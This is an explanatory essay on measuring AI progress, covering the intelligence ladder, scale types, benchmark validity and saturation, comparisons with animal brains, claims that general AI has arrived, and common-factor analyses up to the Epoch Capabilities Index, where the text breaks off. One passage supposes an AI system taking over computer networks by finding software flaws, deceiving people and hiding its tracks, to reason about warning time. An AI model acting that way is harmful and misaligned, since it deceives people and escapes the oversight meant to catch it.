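# Measuring AI progress when AI minds are unlike animal minds

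## Scales, tests and the animal ladder

Measuring AI progress means putting numbers on what AI systems can do, so that people can compare systems with each other and over time. Developers, governments and forecasters rely on these numbers, sometimes to decide when a system needs extra safeguards. For that purpose, a number needs a unit. *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives the example "it moved 5". Until someone adds metres or feet, nobody can tell how far the thing went or enforce a speed limit on it. AI capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it tends to do it. It is not settled whether capability has such a unit, or whether measurements of it rise when the danger does.

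The most familiar picture of AI progress is a ladder, with a mouse on a low rung and a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein on successively higher ones. AI climbs past each in turn. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the assumption behind this picture the "linear model of intelligence", which holds that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on a single line from less to more intelligent.

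Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, redrew this line in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life the scale seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because those are the minds that people deal with. Yudkowsky added the mouse and the chimp, placed the village idiot and Einstein almost together, and left a long stretch to the right for minds beyond any human. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by minor genetic adjustments, while a chimp's brain differs from both by far more. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be way off to the right.

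The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same picture in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He argued that AI progress would continue past human level, saying "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." In his account, AI needs many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimp, and more again to reach that of the village idiot, but it passes the physicist Ed Witten a few moments later.

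Both men used the ladder to warn that if the gap between ordinary and exceptional people is small, AI could cross it before anyone has adjusted. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with hypothetical dates. An AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030 might reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander also cites evidence against a small gap from Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

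The distance between two species on the ladder depends on how it is measured. Bostrom argued in the same talk that only fairly minor changes separate Witten's brain from that of Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word-symbols, since their last common ancestor lived only about 250,000 generations ago. Yet the difference in what the two species have built is enormous. Alexander ran into a similar problem on Slate Star Codex with the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size that allows for body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is bigger than the step from chimp to human as a ratio (a factor of five against three) but smaller as a difference (2 units against 5). Alexander leaves open which comparison is right.

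### What a number permits

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) supplies the usual vocabulary for this problem. It sorts scales into four kinds by how much their numbers mean. The lowest kind, the nominal scale, only labels things, and the other three are the ones that matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since second place comes before third but the gap between them could be a minute or an hour. An interval scale also has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios change in the conversion because the zero on both scales is a convention, so 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as length, mass and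 the Kelvin temperature scale do. In kelvins, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, so the second temperature is about 3.5% hotter than the first.

On a ratio scale, one can replace every reading x with ax, where a is positive, which changes the unit. On an interval scale, one can replace x with ax + b, which also moves the zero. On an ordinal scale, one can apply any function that preserves the order of the readings. A claim about amounts is meaningful only if it stays true under every replacement the scale allows.

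Everyday statements about AI need different kinds of scale. "Model A is better than model B" needs only a scale that ranks the models. "Progress is speeding up" compares an earlier step with a later one, so it needs a scale with equal steps. Lewis (2026) adds in *General capability* that "ten times better" and "exponential" also need a true zero.

Exam marks show how easy it is to confuse one kind of scale with another. A pupil with 6 out of 10 has 50% more marks than a pupil with 4 out of 10, because marks are a count and a count has a true zero. It does not follow that the first pupil is 50% better at mathematics. If the teacher adds ten questions so easy that both pupils get them all right, the marks become 16 and 14 out of 20 and the lead shrinks to 14%, though neither pupil's ability has changed. Equal differences in marks also need not mean equal differences in ability. If a third pupil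 scored 3 on the original test, it would not follow that the gap in ability between the pupils with 4 and 6 is twice the gap between those with 3 and 4. The marks support only a ranking of the pupils by ability, and that ranking is only probably right.

### From the score to what one cares about

Lewis splits the problem into two steps, from the score to the thing tested and from the thing tested to what one cares about. Both steps hold in sprinting, where a person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. In football, a stopwatch measures a player's running speed very well, so the first step holds, but the second fails because footballing ability does not rise in proportion to speed. For agility or ball control, even the first step is doubtful, because equal gains on an agility test need not be equal gains in agility. Claims about the size of a difference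 need both steps to be close to lawlike, though claims about order can tolerate a good deal of looseness.

In psychology, a construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, stress that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Scores on a set of sums, for example, can be good evidence about arithmetic but poor evidence about reasoning in general. They describe two problems, both taken from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may leave out part of the construct, as a mathematics exam without geometry would. Or scores may depend on something outside the construct, as when a pupil who can do the sums fails because the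 questions are hard to read.

One way to check what a benchmark measures is to see which other scores its scores correlate with. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. Models that do well on one should do well on the other, which is convergent validity. Scores on the two should also correlate more closely with each other than with scores on, say, a geography quiz, which is discriminant validity. If MATH scores track geography scores just as closely, there is little reason to think that the two benchmarks measure mathematics in particular, and they may instead measure a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

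### How people test a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces text in reply. The standard way to test one is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use GSM8K as their worked example. Its tasks are grade-school math word problems, its scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer, and its construct, the ability it is meant to measure, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. They judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about using it as a test of logical reasoning. They also note that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same type. This is probably due to contamination, meaning that the training text included test questions or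 close variants of them.

GSM8K does fairly well here compared with other benchmarks. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles (78%) defined what they set out to measure, but close to half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The choice of questions can also bias a score in ways that are easy to miss. A benchmark that borrows from an exam taken without calculators inherits numbers that the examiners picked to make the arithmetic easy, so it is a poor test of how a model performs with harder numbers.

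Question-and-answer tests miss much of what current systems do, so testers also set agent tasks. An agent is a model that receives a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and acts in many steps, using the result of each step in the next. A program or a person then checks the outcome. In one benchmark from the review, the model carries out real people's shopping requests on a mock website. Fewer than a tenth of the 445 benchmarks reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

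The same model can score quite differently on the same benchmark depending on how testers run it. Small changes in the wording of a question can affect the score, and so can tools. GSM8K's developers gave their model a calculator, so a tester who leaves it out is running a somewhat different test. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a system to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. Bean and colleagues mention an experiment by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from answers that the models seldom produced. The models could do the tasks, but a single attempt would usually not have shown it. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that a capability is absent.

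Over time, benchmarks also stop separating the best models, and testers then call them saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would tend to produce. If R is the result, the saturation index is exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when the gap is relatively large.

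If the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 90%, their method gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, an R of about 0.5 and an index of about 0.78, which they class as high. If the fifth best model had scored 80%, the index would have been about 0.002.

Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends on their decision to replace the number of questions in the textbook formula with its square root, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If all 10,000 questions in the example are counted, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the benchmark looks far from saturated. When they used the full count for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The index is therefore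 more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for measuring how saturated each one is.

Saturation can be good news, because models bunched near the top of a valid benchmark may have mastered the task. But the test may instead have become too small or too easy to show the differences that remain between them. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so their index can also be high on a benchmark where every leading model does badly. Scores that level off near 100% do not show that AI progress has slowed, because they have little room left to rise.

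### The human precedent

Psychologists met most of these problems first, when they tested people's intelligence. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, even tests as different as reaction time and general knowledge. A common factor is a single hidden variable that accounts for much of this correlation. For human mental tests, psychologists call it *g*. In the simplest version, a person's score on a test is their value on the common factor multiplied by a weight for that test, plus a part specific to that test. With scores in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their weights, so weights of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. The calculation uses only differences among people, so it can't be used to measure how far apart a person and a mouse are.

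IQ turns test results into one conventional number. In the classical method, testers rank a person's total against a reference sample, convert the rank into a position on a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Someone who outscores 84% of the sample gets 115, someone who outscores 97.7% gets 130, and someone who outscores 99.9% gets about 145. Lewis points out that the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by stipulation, and that it otherwise hardly makes sense to ask whether they are the same amount of "smarter". An IQ of 150 also doesn't make someone 50% cleverer than average, because the average of 100 is a convention too. If testers had set it at 0, the same reasoning would make that person infinitely cleverer.

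IQ scores predict school results and job performance fairly well, and people with higher scores die less often in accidents. But IQ is a poor measure of change over time because testers reset the average to 100 with each new sample. The average therefore stayed at 100 while raw scores rose through most of the twentieth century.

Researchers disagree about how far these scales and tests apply to AI. Some hold that ordinary ideas of intelligence do not fit AI systems at all, because these systems combine superhuman and subhuman performance in ways that no person or animal does. Others hold that AI systems can be ranked on one general scale, since a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest. A third group would measure AI systems in units of human performance, such as the time a skilled person needs for the tasks a system can complete. Some theorists want a definition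 of intelligence that applies to any mind and does not refer to humans. Other researchers would test AI systems the way psychologists test animals and infants, with controlled experiments that rule out simpler explanations for a success.

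## The view that ordinary ideas of intelligence do not fit AI systems

People usually judge a mind from a small sample of what it does. They assume, for example, that someone who can explain a difficult proof can also count the chairs in a room. This works because people resemble one another, and to a lesser extent animals, in ways that AI systems need not. Critics of the ordinary idea of intelligence say that it depends on these resemblances, so anyone who applies it to AI will guess wrongly about what a system can do.

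AI systems can fail at tasks that seem easy for anyone with their other abilities. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum post, gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. The model could write Python code and dozens of languages, yet it needed hundreds of hours and a lot of help to finish a Pokémon game. According to the post, no upbringing could produce a human with that combination of abilities.

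One commenter explained the word count by saying that language models read and write text as tokens, chunks that do not line up neatly with words. Meeting the request was therefore roughly as hard as it would be for a person to improvise a talk and stop at the 269th word beginning with T. Another commenter pointed out that animals do not fit the assumption perfectly either. A chimp probably plans a route through the treetops better than any human athlete, and bees can reportedly count to four or five, higher than some mammals can.

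People also treat skill as a sign of the capacity to learn. A student who passes a bar exam has mastered a large body of unfamiliar material in a few years, so an employer can reasonably expect them to learn other new material. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), but only after training on a vast body of text. Its predecessor GPT-3 learned from about half a trillion words, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. GPT-4's score is therefore weaker evidence of how quickly it would learn a subject missing from its training text.

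Abilities also normally belong to one body with one history. A surgeon's skill stays with the surgeon and comes from a single career. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, train some of them further and give others a web browser. A commenter on the forum post noted that ChatGPT could not accurately work out the results of JavaScript programs, but could once someone connected it to software that runs them. Another forum discussion, *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, includes the suggestion that human abilities go together because nearly all people have approximately the same architecture. AI systems lack that architecture and the evolutionary past that produced it.

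Finally, animals' goals come from the need to survive. A hungry rat wants the food at the end of the maze, so when it doesn't get there, the experimenter can usually conclude that the maze was too hard. Even the octopus, whose brain is very unlike a human one, has to find food, navigate and mate. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that an AI system has no such needs and gets its goals from its makers. What it attempts depends on its training and the user's request, which is one reason testers need elicitation.

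### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use differences like these to argue against the linear model of intelligence, which ranks intelligence on a single scale. The model usually divides AI into stages. Narrow AI does one kind of thing, perhaps brilliantly. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, matches people across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence exceeds them in practically all of them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it still ranks below humans on this scale because it could only play chess. Claims that intelligence is growing exponentially also depend on such a scale, since they require a single quantity to measure.

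They first object to the human milestone in the middle, calling "human-level" a shifting standard because people revise it whenever a machine reaches it. Scientific American traces the revisions from chess to the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo defeated the best players between 2015 and 2017, and then to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed that test in 2025, and the news hardly covered it. Such revisions can be reasonable, since people may have discovered that good chess takes less general ability than they had supposed, but they make it impossible to measure progress by the distance to human level.

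The standard is also vague, because it leaves open how much each ability should count. Suppose that model A scores 95 in mathematics, 40 in planning and 60 in persuasion, while model B scores 70 in all three. If the tests count equally, A averages 65 and B is ahead. If mathematics counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, A averages 77 and is ahead. When the other two tests share the remaining weight equally, A leads if mathematics counts for more than about 44%. To say which model is more intelligent, one would then have to know whether mathematics makes up more or less than 44% of intelligence, and it is hard to see what could settle that.

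Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point with an imaginary "Model X" that puts a system's intelligence at 3.56. There will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. The formula also need not be a weighted average. They mention formulas that heavily penalize serious incompetence. In an extreme version, a system is only as intelligent as its worst score, so B gets 70 and A gets 40.

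They also call the standard "arguably unprincipled". Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell, so it is unclear why humans should be the yardstick. A test designed around human strengths will tend to leave out what people do badly, such as holding a lot in working memory, reading quickly and calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. One practical answer is that AI systems will mostly do human work in a human world. That is a good reason to test them on human tasks, but it doesn't make the results a measure of intelligence as such.

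All this would matter less if the composite score measured something real and unified, as different thermometers all measure temperature. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it does. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing. It is unclear why this ability should belong to the same construct as solving verbal puzzles, but leaving it out would ignore a large part of human cognition. IQ tests don't settle the matter, because anything they show about people depends on correlations between abilities within one species. Language models already score above the human average on these tests, but this doesn't show that they have the other abilities that people with such scores usually have.

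Some cognitive scientists accept *g*, the common factor in human test scores, but doubt that general intelligence is a mechanism. On their view, *g* summarises how people differ, and many separate features of the brain may contribute to it, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. They take intelligence itself to be just the use of information to reach a goal in some environment. A brilliant move in ordinary chess, for example, is a blunder in the variant where players try to lose all their pieces. There would then be as many intelligences as goals and environments, and no single mechanism that developers could make more powerful.

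How much the choice of weights matters depends partly on how strongly abilities are correlated. If systems that do well at one thing also do well at everything else, almost any set of weights will rank them in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Their evidence for weak correlations comes mainly from people and animals, though, and scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise together.

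Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose comparing intelligences by likeness instead of ranking them along a line. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles that of the people making the comparison, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. An intelligence can be outwardly familiar, meaning that it behaves as those people do on tasks that require intelligence, even if it uses different mechanisms and so is inwardly strange. The Turing test checks only for outward familiarity in conversation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect strange intelligence to mix superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single field. They also take up a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that AI could become superhuman in many respects without first resembling a normal person, so anyone who treats humanlike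 AI as the signal that superintelligence is near could miss its approach.

They then apply the idea to single test results. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) gets it badly wrong. Some critics concluded that classifiers had never learned the concepts behind the labels, but experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 indicated that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that people can't see. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, much as people do when an optical illusion fools them. Neither one such mistake nor one brilliant result shows how capable the program is in general.

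A single failure can still matter a great deal. A hospital that wants to use a classifier on scans has good reason to care about one bizarre error, whatever it implies about intelligence. The argument also does not rule out drawing conclusions about a wide range of abilities from a wide range of tests.

### Abilities out of order

People who accept the ladder may expect a warning. If AI has to pass the dog before the chimp and the chimp before the village idiot, people should notice its progress and governments should have time to react. Critics, who sometimes call this belief in an "AI IQ", reply that AI abilities have not arrived in that order. People once regarded chess and logic as the highest forms of thought, and computers mastered them early. Many then came to regard art and language as the highest forms instead. By 2023, AI systems could write rhyming verse and make near-photographic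 pictures, but they miscounted the letters in a word and drew people with extra fingers. They also talked fluently but often failed to follow simple orders, which is something dogs can do.

The critics conclude that no level on the ladder can serve as a reliable alarm. The abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's larger successor to GPT-2, often surprised researchers. Further training and new tools can also add abilities to an existing model, so even a correct reading of its level might soon be out of date.

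Others reply that an unpredictable order is compatible with a common factor. If a larger model improves at many tasks at once, its abilities are correlated, even if nobody predicted which tasks would improve. A strong common factor would also make early warnings rarer. Suppose that a system needs three skills for a large-scale takeover of computer networks: finding flaws in software, deceiving people and hiding its tracks. If the skills improve together, the first system that is dangerously good at one may be dangerously good at all of them, so people who accept the AI IQ may have little time to act once the number they are watching rises. If the skills improve separately, a system with only one of them may cause a survivable incident first. People who reject the AI IQ therefore have some reason to expect warnings, though they can't tell which ability will be involved.

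The examples of silly failure are now less convincing. A commenter on the *“Intelligence scale”* post gave the 269-word request to o3, a newer OpenAI model, and it succeeded. The Pokémon example was weaker than the post first suggested. The post's writer had thought that Gemini could not finish the game at all, and later added a correction.

Even so, AI systems' abilities remain uneven. The paper *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, which denies that AI has reached general intelligence, grants that language models have in some cases correctly solved open problems in mathematics. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel noted in February 2026 that AI systems still struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to perform tasks that require manual dexterity.

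Almost any adult can find a mug in a cluttered kitchen and pick it up, while very few can settle an open question in mathematics. AI's success at the mathematics does not imply that it can pick up the mug. The comparison is loose, because language models are the systems that have settled such questions, while dexterity is mainly a problem for robots.

### Comparisons with animal brains

Some researchers still compare machines with animals, but by computing power instead of behaviour. The best-known attempt is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, on when AI would become transformative, meaning roughly as consequential as the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train such a system, using several biological reference points, including the computing power of the human brain and all the computation in animal brains over the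 course of evolution. Cotra then projected when developers would be able to afford that much computation, allowing for bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms.

The report supported the brain comparison by claiming that computer vision models are about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, posting as guicost, checked this claim in *how does bee learning compare with machine learning*. In a 2004 maze experiment, bees saw a sample picture and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. The experimenters first rewarded each bee about 80 times for finding an identical picture, then tested whether the bees would match pictures by category, such as one landscape with another. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

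For comparison, guicost picked a vision model that chose among five categories with 72.8% accuracy after learning from one example of each. By a rough conversion, the bees would have reached about 55% with five options. The model needed about 20 million arithmetic operations per picture. A bee's brain has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, from which guicost estimated that the part responsible for seeing and learning does the equivalent of 4 billion operations a second. At five seconds per choice, that is 20 billion operations, 1,000 times as many as the model used.

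The factor of 1,000 is very uncertain. Estimates of a brain's computing power could be off by a factor of a hundred, and the five seconds were a guess. The comparison also favoured the model, which only classified pictures, while a bee's brain also controls flight. Bees also needed far fewer examples to learn a new task. The model ranks first by computation used and the bee by examples needed, so an overall ranking again depends on arbitrary weights.

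Cotra's forecast, according to the essay *Biological Anchors*, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022 Cotra's estimate had moved to about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of the forecast's premises held up. Spending and chip prices went roughly as Cotra had assumed, but algorithms became about 200% more efficient each year instead of 30%. Effective computing power, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of its use, therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that compounds to growth of about 140,000-fold instead of about 600-fold. With the newer figures, a successor to Cotra's model gives a date of 2030.

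The error also shows why computing power is a poor unit of capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same amount of computation produces more ability every year. Comparisons with brains have the further problem that systems of similar size can have different abilities. The forum post *gpt 175bee* illustrates this by jokingly proposing a unit called the beepower, equal to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because a bee's forebrain has about a billion synapses. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, rates 175 beepower, even though it can write essays and cannot find nectar.

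### Larger than a person by any reasonable measure

The best-known reply to the claim that "human-level" means nothing is a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) published on April Fools' Day. It gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, volume, weight or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". There are infinitely many such measures, the argument goes, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. Garfinkel and colleagues concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

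Cargo ships are still larger than people, so something must be wrong with the proof. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 newsletter essay, makes the same point about AI. It defines AGI as the point when nobody can find a way that AI is less capable than humans. That point may be hard to date, just as nobody could name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimp, but it still arrives. Chimps may remain better than adult humans at a few things, but they survive only as long as humans let them, because humans can reshape the world.

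The earlier example shows the limits of this reply. A model that scores above 70 on all three tests beats B under any weights, and also when models are ranked by their worst score. Suppose instead that a model C beats B on two of the three tests, with scores of 99, 99 and 40. B has the higher weighted average only if the third test gets more than 49% of the weight, which few people would defend. C therefore ranks above B under almost any weights people would defend, but the size of its lead varies from 29 points if the third test counts for nothing to about 9 if all three count equally. B still ranks above C if only the worst score counts.

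The analogy with size is also limited because each measure in the parody has a well-defined unit, such as metres for a ship's length or tonnes for its weight, while scores for planning or persuasion have no such unit. The comparison is also easiest when one side is far ahead, but developers and governments want a measure mainly for the years before that.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI's weak spots will last. In the discussion of the *"Intelligence scale"* post, one commenter expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would describe the change reasonably well. The post's writer thought it would be a poor description even then. A reader of the newsletter essay expected very capable systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb, as very capable people do,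 and added that this would make the danger from AI look weirder without removing it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think a lopsided superhuman system is much more likely than one that beats people at virtually everything. The parody does not refute that prediction, but it does show that the lack of a defined finishing line doesn't prevent AI from overtaking people.

### The claim that general AI is already here

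Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, accept that AI is an alien kind of intelligence but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about the word "general". In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, they argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson reports in the university's account of the comment that they began by removing requirements that no human meets. In their view, a generally intelligent being need not be perfect, master every field or work as a human brain does. They compare a model's tendency to make things up to human false memories and cognitive biases.

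Chen and colleagues assess the evidence in tiers because they think no single test is decisive. The lowest tier covers ordinary literacy and conversation, at the level of the Turing test, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. They judge that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

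*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew objections from several philosophers. Tim Maudlin wrote that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any test conducted by keyboard without being intelligent. On this view, people infer intelligence from other humans' behaviour because they already know that the behaviour comes from a human brain, and this knowledge is legitimate evidence, not bias. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but when critics say that some of those tasks involve a body, Chen and colleagues dismiss the requirement as human-centred.

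The two sides also disagree about learning speed. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one year. That is true of chess, and it would be enough if the question were only what a system can do now. It is less convincing as a reply to people who use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn new things, because they care about the nine extra years.

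Critics also object to inferring intelligence from performance. Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, since benchmarks test specific capabilities under controlled conditions. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) holds that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that they understand anything. Bergen, one of the four, denies that anyone has such an explanation: developers have built highly capable systems "but we do not understand why we were successful." Nobody can work out whether a model can prove a given theorem just from knowing that it predicts text one token at a time.

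How a system produces its answers matters for measurement mainly when testers want to predict its performance on tasks they have not tried. A look-up table and a reasoner with the same score have shown the same capability on the test, but only the reasoner is likely to cope with a question whose answer was not stored. Controlled experiments can sometimes distinguish the two. The verdict of Chen and colleagues is less helpful here, even if it is correct. They concede that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, and they rely on clear cases, with humans on one side and pocket calculators on the other. Two successive AI models could both fall on the human side, which would not show which was more capable or by how much.

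## The view that AI systems can be ranked on one general scale

Test scores might rank AI models even if nobody agrees on what "intelligence" means. The case for a single number is that models good at mathematics tend to be good at programming and science too, so one number captures much of what the separate scores show.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked how closely benchmarks agree on the order of models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Cases like the imaginary models A and B, where the choice of weights determines which model ranks higher, are therefore possible but not typical. A single number based on this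 agreement could also help testers predict a model's score on a benchmark it has not taken, and compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark suits both.

### Extracting the common factor

Researchers often use principal component analysis to extract a common factor. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among models. If the scores are in standard units and every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance. That is 20% for five uncorrelated tests and 60% for five tests that all correlate at 0.5. With 27 tests that all correlate at 0.5, it falls to 52%, so using fewer tests makes the common factor look somewhat stronger. Factor analysis, a closely related method, is designed to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each.

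The first large analyses disagreed about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) examined the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human mental tests, but three factors described the scores better than one. These corresponded roughly to comprehension, reasoning and the raw ability to predict text, and together accounted for 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with only 29 models, but a second analysis using a method better suited to small samples produced much the same three groups.

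In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether the models had intelligence or only achievement, like that of a student who has memorised a textbook.

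Newer studies have found an even stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor accounting for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. For five human tests, the formula above gives about 60%.

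The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of text prediction. Later studies relied mainly on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so they could not have found a separate factor for text prediction. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to sets of tests that do not cover the full range of relevant abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* similarly warns that its own strong factor may mean many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, and says testers need more distinct ones.

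### What inflates the correlation

Public collections of models contain many slight variants of a few base models, and counting them all can make a common factor look better established than it is. Suppose a collection has only two base models, one of which is better at both reading and arithmetic. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation between the tests is exactly 1. Adding a hundred lightly retrained copies of each model would keep the correlation close to 1. The sample would then contain about 200 models, but the only independent comparison would still be the one between the two base models.

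Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates in three ways, which left samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591. The results were very similar, so slight variants probably don't explain their general factor. That explanation can't be ruled out entirely, because the strictest method compared only the models' names and sizes, and two models with different names can come from the same base.

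Release dates may matter more. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, recent models are better than early ones at almost everything, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks. To allow for this, Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend over time to the scores on each benchmark and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that were good for their time on one benchmark therefore tended to be good for their time on others.

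Some of the remaining correlation may come from size, since developers often release small and large models together. Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. Larger models may be better at most things, so the influence of size does not make the common factor spurious, but the factor could partly reflect how much developers spent.

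### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is the most developed attempt to put AI systems on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks using an item response model, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between a test-taker's ability and a task's difficulty. Educational testers developed such models to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which in slightly shortened notation is:

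score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

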